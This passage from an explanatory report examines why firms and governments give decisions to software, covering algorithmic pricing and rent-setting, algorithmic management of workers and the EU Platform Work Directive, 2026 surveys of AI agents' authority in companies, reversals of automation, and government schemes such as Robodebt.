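- **Firms can measure results almost immediately.** They can see within seconds whether a trade made money, so they soon learn when a machine does better.
- **A firm bears much of the cost of its own mistakes.** Knight lost $460 million, which gave others a strong reason to improve their controls. The costs were not entirely private, because Knight's orders also moved the prices of dozens of stocks by more than 5%.
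- **Most of the relevant information is already in digital form.** People kept an advantage mainly where it was not, as when a broker on the floor sensed who might want to buy a large block of shares.

Auctions for online advertising space nearly fit this description. They take place while a web page loads, and advertisers soon see who clicked. Missile defence is similarly fast, but real attacks are too rare to provide much evidence of performance, and a mistake can kill people who had no part in the decision.

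Car lending differs from trading in most of these respects. Borrowers care about delays of minutes or days, not thousandths of a second. Alder may not learn for years whether a loan was good, and applicants it wrongly refuses bear much of the harm. Alder could lose customers by being slow, but it still has time for an officer to read a file. Retail pricing is closer to trading, because a shop can see its rivals' prices and its own sales every day, but an hour-old price seldom puts a shop out of business.

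## Software that sets prices and manages workers

Many firms use software to set petrol prices or decide who works on Saturday, even though a person would have ample time to do either. The need for speed partly explains automation in financial trading, but it can't be the only reason for it here. Firms can see their rivals' prices but rarely know how rivals manage their staff, so the evidence on how competitors affect one another is much better for pricing than for managing workers.

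### When both petrol stations buy the software

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public list shows which stations bought it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred this from the stations' prices. A station that switches to software may change its prices more often and react faster to a neighbour's changes. The economists searched each station's history for structural breaks, which are dates when a pattern shifts abruptly and stays different. A new manager could also cause one such shift, so they looked for stations where several measures of pricing behaviour changed within about four weeks. Most breaks came around the time the software went on sale, which supports the method, although it must still misclassify some stations.

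Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect their profits. For example, a station on a newly busy road might earn more and also have more money for software. Assad and colleagues therefore compared stations by whether their brand's headquarters had decided to adopt the software. That decision makes a station more likely to use the software regardless of traffic on its own road, so the comparison removes the effect of the busy road. It would still be misleading if brands that bought the software also did something else that raised margins, such as starting a loyalty scheme.

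Adoption raised margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. In a 2020 draft, Assad and her co-authors estimated the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted. The published version has revised estimates but shows the same pattern.

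If the software had simply predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) concludes that the software may have softened competition.

This gives stations an unusual reason to follow a rival. Suppose two stations on the same road each sell 10,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents a litre, earning €800 a day. The software costs €50 a day. If one station buys it, margins stay the same and that station earns €750. If both buy it, margins rise to 10 cents and each earns €950, assuming drivers buy as much petrol as before.

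The first station gains only if the second follows, and the second gains €150 a day by following. Their choices are strategic complements, as in the coordination game between Alder and Birch. But both lenders in that game preferred to keep their officers, while both stations prefer the software, so neither station would welcome a rule that kept people in charge of prices. Drivers pay an extra €400 a day. A station that holds out still earns €800, so it follows its rival to earn more rather than to avoid a loss.

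Assad and colleagues measured how adoption affected margins, not whether one station's adoption caused another's. The timing of the breaks suggests a common cause, because a new product became available nationwide at once. Headquarters also made the decision for many stations, so few of these decisions can have been responses to a nearby competitor, though one headquarters may have copied another.

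Prices alone do not show who made the final decision either. A station manager might approve each change, set limits in advance or do nothing. At Zalando, the fashion retailer that blocked some of its managers' discounts at random, software set prices but people could overrule it.

### How one fast retailer can raise everyone's prices

Software can also raise prices when only one competitor has the best version. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked allergy medicine prices at the five largest online retailers of these medicines. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them every Sunday morning. The fastest retailers responded quickly when slower ones changed a price. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

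To see why, suppose two online shops sell the same medicine. Each sells 1,000 packets a week, minus 200 for every dollar of its own price, plus 150 for every dollar of its rival's. For simplicity, the packets cost the shops nothing. At first both shops set prices once a week, at the same moment. Then Shop B buys software that reprices every hour.

| | Shop A's price | Shop B's price | Shop A's weekly profit | Shop B's weekly profit |
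|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reprice weekly | $4.00 | $4.00 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Only B reprices hourly | $4.78 | $4.29 | $3,288 | $3,687 |

Shop A now knows that B will respond to whatever price it sets on Sunday. A price cut would win few customers, because B would cut its own price within the hour. If A raises its price, B will raise its price too, but by less. So both shops charge more than before, with B still undercutting A. Both earn more because their customers pay higher prices.

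Shop A benefits from its rival's software without buying any. If it bought the same software, the two would be equally fast, prices would return to $4.00, and A's profit would fall to $3,200. A should therefore stay slow, as in the city with room for only one automated lender. Brown and MacKay show more generally that firms free to choose their speed will choose different speeds. This may be why two large retailers still changed prices only on Sundays, though old computer systems could also be the reason.

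The result changes if both shops use formulas that respond to each other's prices. Suppose each shop's software charges $2.86 plus half of its rival's price. Both prices settle at about $5.71. Neither shop can earn more by choosing a different price, because if it cuts its price by 10 cents, its rival's software automatically cuts by 5 cents. Brown and MacKay show that simple formulas like this can support prices as high as a cartel would choose, without an agreement or threat of punishment.

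A formula has this effect only if the rival believes the shop will stick to it. A manager who approved every price might abandon the formula to win quick sales, and the rival would expect that. Removing the manager makes the shop's commitment more believable. A shop could therefore profit from giving up human approval even if its manager chose prices as well as the software does.

Brown and MacKay also fitted their model to the allergy medicines and compared the result with a simulated market in which all five retailers set prices at the same time. In the model, the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and the retailers' profits by 10%, and reduced the benefit to consumers by 4%. These figures depend on the model correctly describing how shoppers choose between retailers. The price patterns in the data are evidence that doesn't rely on this assumption, and they are hard to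 explain if retailers set prices simultaneously.

A manager at Shop B who compared profits before and after adopting the software would correctly conclude that the software earned more. But customers paid more for the same packets. Software can outperform people on the measure a firm tracks without serving customers better, so its spread through an industry is not evidence that customers prefer it. The gain in profit would also disappear if the market became competitive again.

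Pricing formulas can go badly wrong when nobody sets a limit. Brown and MacKay describe two sellers of a book on Amazon. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million. At that rate, a $40 book would reach that price in about 56 rounds. A maximum price of $100 would have prevented this without either seller having to approve every price.

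### Competitors that rent the same pricing software

Competing firms may buy their software from the same supplier. Clark and Ershov discuss the concern that such a supplier could become the hub of a cartel, linking customers who would never have to speak to one another.

A supplier of pricing software doesn't necessarily earn the most by keeping its customers' prices high all the time. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022), Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies cartels, modelled a supplier that designs its software to earn as much as possible from selling it. If the software always kept prices high, a firm could profit by not buying it and undercutting the firms that did, so fewer firms would pay for it. Harrington finds that the supplier instead makes prices respond more strongly to changes in demand than competing firms would choose. This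 harms customers and benefits the industry, even though the supplier has not organized a cartel. Firms that buy the same software may also end up with similar prices without copying one another, as Endacott and Leonardi predict.

The main legal test of pricing software has involved rents. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that it weakened competition by using confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents. According to the complaint, the software also made it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. Landlords could have recommendations take effect automatically, while managers still had formal authority to choose a different rent but had to give a reason.

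In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage. The company agreed to stop using competitors' private data when it calculates a rent, and to train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old. A month earlier, New York had passed a law against software that coordinates rents between landlords. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers shared pricing software in any industry, and forbids anyone to coerce a firm into adopting the prices the software recommends.

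These rules mainly restrict data sharing and pressure on users. They don't prevent a landlord from letting software set every rent from the landlord's own records. California's rule against coercion protects a manager's freedom to reject the software's recommendations, but it helps only if the landlord wants its managers to use that freedom. If the shared software makes landlords more money, they may prefer that managers accept them.

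### How firms use software to manage workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or dismiss workers. It includes software that doesn't use AI, such as a fixed rule that offers the next shift to whoever has worked the fewest hours.

The best-known employer survey comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It questioned 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries in 2024 and published the results in 2025. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes them. The survey covered 15 uses of software in three groups. Instruction tools allocate schedules, tasks and clients or tell people how to do a job. Monitoring tools track things like working time, speed, location and the tone of emails. Evaluation tools set targets, rank workers, and reward or punish performance.

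| Firms with at least one tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| To instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| To monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| To evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Of any kind | 90% | 79% | 40% |

More than three quarters of the American managers said their firms provided at least ten of the 15 tools, while most Japanese adopters used only one type. Across the six countries, firms were more willing to let software help reward good work (23%) than punish poor work (14%).

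About 60% of managers who used the tools said their own decisions had improved, mainly because they had more information and autonomy and could decide faster. Yet nearly two thirds reported at least one problem. The most common were that nobody was clearly accountable for wrong decisions (28%), that managers could not follow the software's logic (27%) and that the software did not adequately protect workers' health (27%). Because managers were judging their own decisions, the 60% figure is much weaker evidence than the experiments that compared decisions with and without human review.

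The OECD's adoption rates cover software that "fully or partially" automates a managerial task, so they count a program that suggests a rota alongside one that dismisses people. The figures don't show how often managers can override the software, or how often they do. The managers' reports of greater autonomy suggest that many of them still make the final decision. But a manager may also feel more autonomous because she no longer has to consult her own boss, even if the software decides most of what happens to her staff.

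Other surveys give very different numbers. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, compares four surveys from 2024. In one, only 14.5% of European workplaces reported using algorithmic management, compared with the OECD's 79%. In another, 42.3% of workers said that it affected them. Denmark had the highest share of any EU country in that survey, at 70.1%, but was below the EU average in a third. The surveys worded their questions differently, and some asked workers while others asked employers. A researcher who compared an early survey using a narrow definition with a later one using a broad definition could therefore find rapid growth in algorithmic management even if its use had not changed.

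De Micheli and colleagues also conclude that most tools in ordinary European firms only supply information or propose decisions, such as rotas, for a manager to approve. This is good evidence that software can spread very widely through management while people keep the power to decide, although managers may approve rotas without reading them.

### From delivery apps to ordinary firms

Researchers first used the term "algorithmic management" in 2015 to describe how ride-hailing companies organize their drivers. The companies' software assigns jobs, sets pay and can suspend a driver's account, often with no manager involved.

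The platforms were built around this software, so most of them never had supervisors who gave up their authority. When a ride-hailing app takes customers from a taxi firm with a human dispatcher, software controls more of the work even if the taxi firm never changes its methods. That would be selection, and a survey of adoption among existing taxi firms could easily miss it.

Platforms may also skip human review because their workers bear much of the cost of mistakes, as borrowers do with some lenders. A wrongly suspended driver may lose thousands of euros, but the platform loses little if many other people are waiting to drive.

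Software that manages workers can make frequent mistakes. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026), Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The true share could be lower, because workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

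Similar software now manages people in warehouses, factories, shops and hospitals. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a review for the EU agency Eurofound, attributes this mainly to more powerful computers and cheaper digital technology. It adds that the pandemic increased demand for software that could supervise people working from home. These are common causes, which can spread software even if employers don't copy one another.

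The OECD also found that in all six countries, high cost was the leading reason firms gave for not adopting such software. Staff resistance came second except in the United States, where a lack of skills was second. A lower price could therefore lead many of these firms to adopt it at the same time. However, these answers don't rule out imitation among adopters, because one firm's reason for not adopting may differ from another's reason for adopting.

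Shared suppliers probably matter as well. According to Riso and colleagues, outside software companies often introduce these systems, and the managers who use them do not always fully understand them. Managers who don't understand a system are poorly placed to overrule it. A supplier can also sell features its customer never asked for. For example, an employer that buys a scheduling program may find that it also ranks workers, and start using the rankings because they are available.

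TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, reports that 55% of surveyed firms in the United States used software to monitor workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6% in the four European countries. Cheap computing and shared suppliers do not easily explain this gap, since suppliers could sell the same product on both continents for much the same price. The OECD suggests that regulation, attitudes, and talks between employers and workers may account for such differences. Any of these could keep competing firms from using a tool they could afford.

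There is much less direct evidence of copying. Some researchers call the spread of these tools beyond delivery apps "the platformisation of work", but the phrase describes only a resemblance. A warehouse may have copied Uber or bought software that solved the same scheduling problem. De Micheli and colleagues report that firms that already use more of these tools are more likely to plan further increases. That can happen without copying other firms, because data from a firm's first tool make the second more useful.

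### The EU's rule that a person must decide on dismissal

About 43 million people in the European Union work through platforms. In 2024, the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, which gives them rights concerning the software that manages them. Member states had to pass their own laws to implement the directive by December 2, 2026.

The Directive sets stricter rules for decisions that can do more harm. Only a person may suspend or dismiss a worker. Software may make other significant decisions, but the worker can then ask for an explanation and a human review, and can contest the result (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The platform must reply within two weeks. It must also employ people with the authority to override the software, and may not punish them for doing so.

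This division keeps the cost of human control low. Suppose a platform has 100,000 couriers and considers suspending 1% of them each month. At 15 minutes a case, reviewing these suspensions takes 250 hours a month, less than two full-time jobs. But if each courier makes ten deliveries a day and someone spends a minute approving each assignment, the platform needs more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. Competition could quickly make human approval of assignments unaffordable, but it is hard to see how it could do the same to human review of suspensions.

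The Directive also covers software that only supports a decision. Riso and colleagues point out that this prevents a platform from escaping the rules by adding a person who approves everything. But the rules cannot guarantee that the person who signs a dismissal has thought about it.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet 444 based on reporting by EUobserver. About ten of the other 23 member states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted eight countries that had not published a draft law, including Germany and Denmark. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such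 delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for introducing whistle-blower protections late.

The delay need not put platforms at a disadvantage in the four countries that met the deadline. A delivery company in Tallinn competes for local customers with other companies in Tallinn, and they must all follow Estonian law. A national rule can therefore protect human decisions in this industry, whereas stock traders could move their business to another exchange. The protection is weaker for translation and other online work, where a platform may compete with companies based outside the EU.

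Platforms can also face penalties before the new laws take effect. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to fire drivers. A fine of that size could easily convince a platform that had found human review too expensive that it is worth the cost.

The Directive does not cover most employees. De Micheli and colleagues note that under EU law, only people who work through platforms have detailed rights to human oversight, explanation and review. A courier who finds work through an app has these rights once her country passes a law implementing the Directive, but a warehouse worker with a permanent job may not, even if similar software assigns her shifts and measures her speed.

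## How much authority companies give AI agents in 2026

An AI agent can read a supplier's invoice, query it by email and pay it. A company that uses agents has to decide how many of these steps they may take without approval. Government statisticians count the businesses that use AI, but most of the evidence on how much authority agents have comes from surveys by consultancies, software companies and trade publications.

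### Official figures on AI use

The share of EU businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports rates from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. In the United States, 24.6% of businesses used AI in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts Census Bureau data.

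American figures from before November 2025 can't be compared with later ones because the Census Bureau changed its question. It used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the question now covers any business function, including simple tasks such as drafting emails. According to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. The figure rose to about 40% by October with the wording unchanged, so some of the growth is real. Because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since October 19, so figures from after that date may not be comparable with earlier ones.

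Estimates of AI use depend as much on which firms are surveyed as on how the question is worded. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. In the Census data for last winter, the figure was 18%. Most American businesses are small, and small businesses use AI less, so weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the Census figure to 32%.

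Most of this use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 American businesses, roughly a tenth of those the Census Bureau contacted. Two thirds of the businesses using AI said it only helped people with their tasks. Among those that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a few. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Among UK businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026, but the law firm CMS (2026) notes that only 10% of those using it did so extensively.

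Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* does not measure how much authority companies give AI, and it groups software that automates workflows with software that assists decisions. A Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized European companies comes closer to measuring authority. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% used AI or algorithmic management and 61% said AI helped them make decisions, but companies described only 2% of decisions as fully automated.

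### What predicts adoption across European industries

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper for the Productivity Institute, Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey compared AI adoption in 24 industries across 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Adoption was lower where more firms said they lacked data or expertise, that AI didn't fit their existing systems, or that it wasn't useful to them. These obstacles became more important over the period, while cost and worries about law and privacy became less important. Adoption was higher in industries that had already invested in digital skills and good organization, and lower where industries with high staff turnover faced strict rules on hiring and firing.

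Cette and colleagues did not test whether adoption by rivals leads firms to adopt AI, and their data would make it hard to do so. Each observation covers a whole industry in one country, such as Italian retail in 2023, so if one Italian shop copied another, both would be part of the same observation. The paper does list possible common causes. Competing firms often hire from the same pool of workers and follow the same employment law, so they may adopt AI together without watching one another. Even these links may not be causal, and Cette and colleagues warn, for example, that firms may complain more about a lack of skills because they have started to use AI.

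### Why surveys of agents' authority disagree

In 2026 surveys, the share of large companies that let AI act alone ranged from zero to 85%. The zero comes from PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), a survey of American companies that make, sell or build goods. Wholesalers used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks listed, more than any other group, but all of them limited agents to looking up information. The 85% comes from the smaller of two surveys by the accounting and consulting firm EY, both described in EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

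IBM also surveyed executives, as *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarizes the largest of these surveys, which the research company Vanson Bourne carried out. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a monthly survey by the technology publication VentureBeat.

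| Survey | Who answered | What counted as authority | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS, May | 60 technology executives at US goods companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | AI may act fully on its own | 0% |
| IBM and Oxford Economics, April to June | 1,667 executives responsible for AI, in 33 countries and territories | Agents can start and complete tasks that span workflows | 48% |
| VentureBeat, August | 140 readers and panel members | Agents already make some changes to live software without human review | 32% of companies with agents |
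| EY US, September | 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | Some systems work without real-time human involvement | 85% of companies with agents |
| Vanson Bourne, November | 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million | AI acts within set rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes without approval | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI |
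| EY and Oxford Economics, December | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | Agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |

One company could truthfully give several of these answers. Suppose Alder has twenty AI systems, and one reorders printer paper without approval while the rest only advise. Alder would belong in EY's 85% because some of its systems work unattended, and in Vanson Bourne's majority because the paper order follows set rules. But it would not be among the 41% whose agents make material decisions, and people would still make nearly all of its decisions.

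The share also falls as the decisions become more specific. In the December survey, 83% of organizations used agents for low-risk internal work, while 21% let them start payments and 19% let them sign and carry out contracts. The payment and contract figures are probably the most useful in any of the surveys, because payments and signatures bind the company and a manager is likely to know whether software can make them. They don't show how large the payments may be or how many an agent makes.

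IBM's 48% is harder to interpret because an agent that completes a task across several departments may have stopped for approval at each one. The executives surveyed were also responsible for their companies' AI, so they had reason to describe it as advanced.

### What sponsors gain from the answers

EY and IBM both sell advice on controlling AI. Pogorelec doesn't name a sponsor for the Vanson Bourne survey, but the only executive quoted runs Avanade, a technology consultancy. All three surveys support the conclusion that companies have adopted AI faster than they have developed controls for it, which benefits firms that sell controls. A sponsor can influence the results without falsifying any answers, by choosing what to ask. For example, 87% of Vanson Bourne's respondents said their organization needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, but few managers would tell a researcher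 that their controls could not be better.

In EY's December survey, 99% of leaders reported at least one problem or near miss with an agent that someone had to correct. EY did not ask how serious these were, so the figure may include both minor errors, such as a misaddressed email, and large financial losses.

### A 19-point fall in one month

VentureBeat's survey seems to show companies taking authority back from agents. In July, 75% of respondents with agents said their companies already let agents make some changes to live software based on automated tests alone, or were building systems to allow this within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The share who expected to keep requiring human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

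About 118 of the August respondents worked at companies with agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about 9 points. If the July sample was of similar size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The samples may still have differed, because VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of volunteers each month. The August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but Plumb finds that the share fell among those people too, from 88% to 61%.

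The comparison may not be reliable, because Plumb also reported that use of OpenAI's tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. Few large companies choose, approve and install software that quickly, so it seems more likely that the August volunteers came from different kinds of companies. If so, that difference could also explain part of the fall in trust. Surveying the same companies each month would show whether it does.

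The 56% also mixes practice with plans, since 32% already allowed unreviewed changes and 24% were working towards them. If a company in the second group drops its plan, it has not taken back any authority. The question also covers only changes to software, a narrow kind of decision. Alder could let an agent update its lending program unreviewed while an officer signed every loan, or let an agent approve loans while a person reviewed every change to the program.

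Among companies that test AI before release, 61% said at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the previous year. Such failures gave companies reason for caution, but Plumb points out that the survey does not establish why respondents became more cautious.

### Signs of pressure to approve faster

In IBM's survey, 75% of executives said that governance, risk or compliance work had delayed action by AI. Such delays correspond to *d* in the earlier calculation of when a human check is worthwhile. But IBM's figure does not show how long the delays were or whether companies lost customers to rivals because of them.

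In Vanson Bourne's survey, 87% of respondents said that AI initiatives needed faster authorization for their company to stay competitive. This refers to approving new AI projects, and a company could do that quickly while still requiring a person to sign off on every decision the AI makes. Asked about priorities, 45% of respondents ranked strong governance among the highest, and only 26% chose deploying AI as quickly as possible.

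The most direct sign of pressure comes from an EY US survey in which 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organization had bypassed its own governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). These organizations set rules and then broke them for speed, which is close to the evidence needed to show that control is hard to keep. But the push for speed may have come from an impatient director rather than a competitor, and the skipped step may have been a form for the legal department rather than a person's approval of the AI's decisions.

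None of these figures shows whether fear of falling behind led a company to give AI more authority. Nasstar's *The AI skills gap uncovered* cites a Microsoft survey of 1,000 senior decision-makers in the UK, in which nearly a quarter worried that competitors were adopting AI faster than they were. In contrast, 84% said they were deploying AI for competitive advantage, but a firm might want an advantage even if no rival had adopted AI. A better question would ask managers whether they would restore human approval if all their competitors did the same.

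Better monitoring may also make companies more willing to let agents act without human approval. In EY's December survey, 6% of organizations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect their mistakes and recover from them. Of these, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. The figures don't establish which came first, and a company may have built the controls because it had already decided to give agents authority. Either way, spending on oversight is a poor measure of how many decisions people still approve.

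### Firms that recruit like their competitors

Researchers can look for copying in what firms do, as well as survey managers about their motives. *AI skill herding and capital investment* (Masi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the AI skills in a firm's job advertisements followed those of its peers, then compared this with how much money investors put into the firm. A second measure used the skills that employees listed in their own profiles.

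Following peers was associated with more equity investment only for firms with absorptive capacity, the ability to find, understand and apply outside knowledge. For a firm that normally attracts $1 million a year in equity investment, following peers was associated with about $630,000 more if the firm had strong scientific and technical staff and was close to centres of AI expertise. If it was close to those centres but lacked the staff, the association was with about $510,000 less. The measure based on job advertisements predicted more investment, but the one based on employees' actual skills did not. Masi and colleagues conclude that investors respond to what a firm signals it will become.

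This partly fits Meyer and Rowan's theory that organizations adopt practices for legitimacy, because investors rewarded a visible promise more than the skills themselves. But they seem to have rewarded it only where the firm could plausibly carry it out. The result is also uncertain. *Herding Toward AI* (Godoy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper from the same project, attributes the gain of about $630,000 to the measure based on employees' profiles, which Masi and colleagues say had no such effect. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and the contrast between signals and skills deserves little weight until the team explains why the two papers disagree.

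Even a flawless version of the study could not prove that firms imitate one another, because it cannot rule out a common cause. If a supplier releases a new lending model, Alder and Birch may both advertise for engineers who can connect it to their records, and the measure would count this as herding. Investment could also cause the herding rather than follow from it, since an investor who puts money into both lenders might tell both to hire AI staff. The randomized experiments on rivals avoid these problems, but they did not measure how much authority companies give AI agents.

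Firms that copy a competitor's automation may be copying automation that doesn't exist. Masi and colleagues cite the American shopping app Nate, whose former chief executive faces charges of telling investors that AI had fully automated its purchases when workers in the Philippines and Romania completed them by hand. A rival that believed such a claim and dismissed its own staff would have automated more than Nate had.

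### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Masi and colleagues report that the company later started hiring people again because customers were getting poorer answers. Klarna kept the assistant but returned some of its work to people and made it easier for customers to reach a person.

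In 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The staff union objected that the number of calls was rising. In August, before the cuts had taken effect, the bank dropped the plan, apologized, and admitted that it had been wrong to treat the jobs as unnecessary.

Both companies restored jobs, but not necessarily authority, since someone who answers customers' questions may have little power to settle anything. The Chinese lender more clearly restored authority when it gave final decisions back to its loan officers in 2023. It did so because of a regulator's cap on interest rates, while one of the other companies reversed course because of poor service and the other because of a union. There is no sign that any of the three was following a competitor.

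Reversals should spread in a coordination game, where firms automated mainly because others had, and stop at the first firm to reverse in a prisoner's dilemma, where automation takes customers from rivals. Suppose both lenders in the earlier payoff tables have automated, and Birch then brings its officers back. In the coordination game, Alder earns $9 million as the only automated lender and would earn $10 million by following Birch, so it follows. Birch loses $2 million a year until Alder does. In the prisoner's dilemma, Birch's reversal raises Alder's profit from $8 million to $12 million, so Alder has a strong reason to stay automated.

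Rivals also hear less about reversals than about adoptions. Suppose twenty lenders announce that they have automated lending decisions, five later bring loan officers back, and only one of the five admits it. Alder would see a failure rate of 5% when the true rate is 25%. The reversals that become public may also be unusual. At the Commonwealth Bank, for example, a union had an interest in publicizing the mistake.

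A company that hears of a failure can also reasonably discount it if the technology has since improved. Klarna's 2024 assistant ran on models that are now several generations old, so a competitor choosing an agent in late 2026 might learn little from it about the quality of current agents, but could still learn that customers want to be able to reach a person.

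## Governments and armed forces

Selection is weak in government because a tax office or a navy almost never closes. A poor way of making decisions can therefore last for decades, whether people or machines make them. Results are also harder to measure. A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but a welfare office that wrongly refuses a claim may learn of its mistake only if the claimant appeals.

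### Four routes from one government to another

Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of a policy from one government to another. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied the spread of anti-smoking rules among the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and found evidence of four mechanisms. The table applies them to a town that might let software decide housing benefit claims.

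| Route | Why the town would adopt | What would weaken the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Another town's results suggest that the software works | Published evidence of its errors |
| Economic competition | A neighbour's cheaper administration lets it cut taxes and attract businesses | A rule that binds both towns |
| Imitation | A larger city that the town admires has done it | The larger city gives it up |
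| Coercion | The national government makes automation a condition of funding | A change in the condition |

Shipan and Volden distinguish officials who learn, by studying a policy and its effects, from those who imitate, by looking at who adopted it. They found that imitation faded sooner than the other influences on adoption, and that larger cities were less prone to it and better at learning. Small councils, which employ few people who can test software, may therefore be the most likely to copy a decision system without checking it.

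Economic competition is probably the weakest of the four in welfare administration, since few businesses decide where to locate based on how benefits are run. But a finance ministry with a budget to meet can press an agency to automate even if no other government has done so.

### Robodebt: debts from a division sum

Australia's Robodebt scheme used data matching and a simple formula rather than AI, but it gave software a great deal of authority over decisions. Australian welfare payments depend on fortnightly earnings, while the tax office records annual income. When the two records disagreed and the recipient did not explain the difference, the system spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in 2023.

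Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she earned nothing. The system would calculate that she was entitled to only A$100 a fortnight and issue a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

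Before Robodebt, officers sometimes used averaging, but they also asked employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find old payslips themselves. An Australian Senate inquiry heard in 2017 that reviews had risen from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The scheme went ahead because it promised large savings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that reached the Cabinet omitted their advice. Nobody had shown that the method calculated debts accurately, and it could not do so for people whose income varied. The department could easily count the debts it raised, so the software seemed to outperform the officers it replaced.

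Tribunal members began ruling against averaging in 2017. The department did not appeal, so those rulings stayed unpublished and set no precedent. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to concede a test case in the Federal Court. That court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. According to the Royal Commission, the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

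Until 2015, a year before Robodebt's full launch, Michigan let software called MiDAS decide by itself that people had committed unemployment fraud. The state's review found that 93% of about 22,000 such decisions were wrong, but it came too late to influence Robodebt's launch. Governments can learn from one another's mistakes only once those mistakes are admitted, and like the lenders that quietly bring back their officers, they have little reason to admit them quickly.

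### The Dutch officials who kept the final decision

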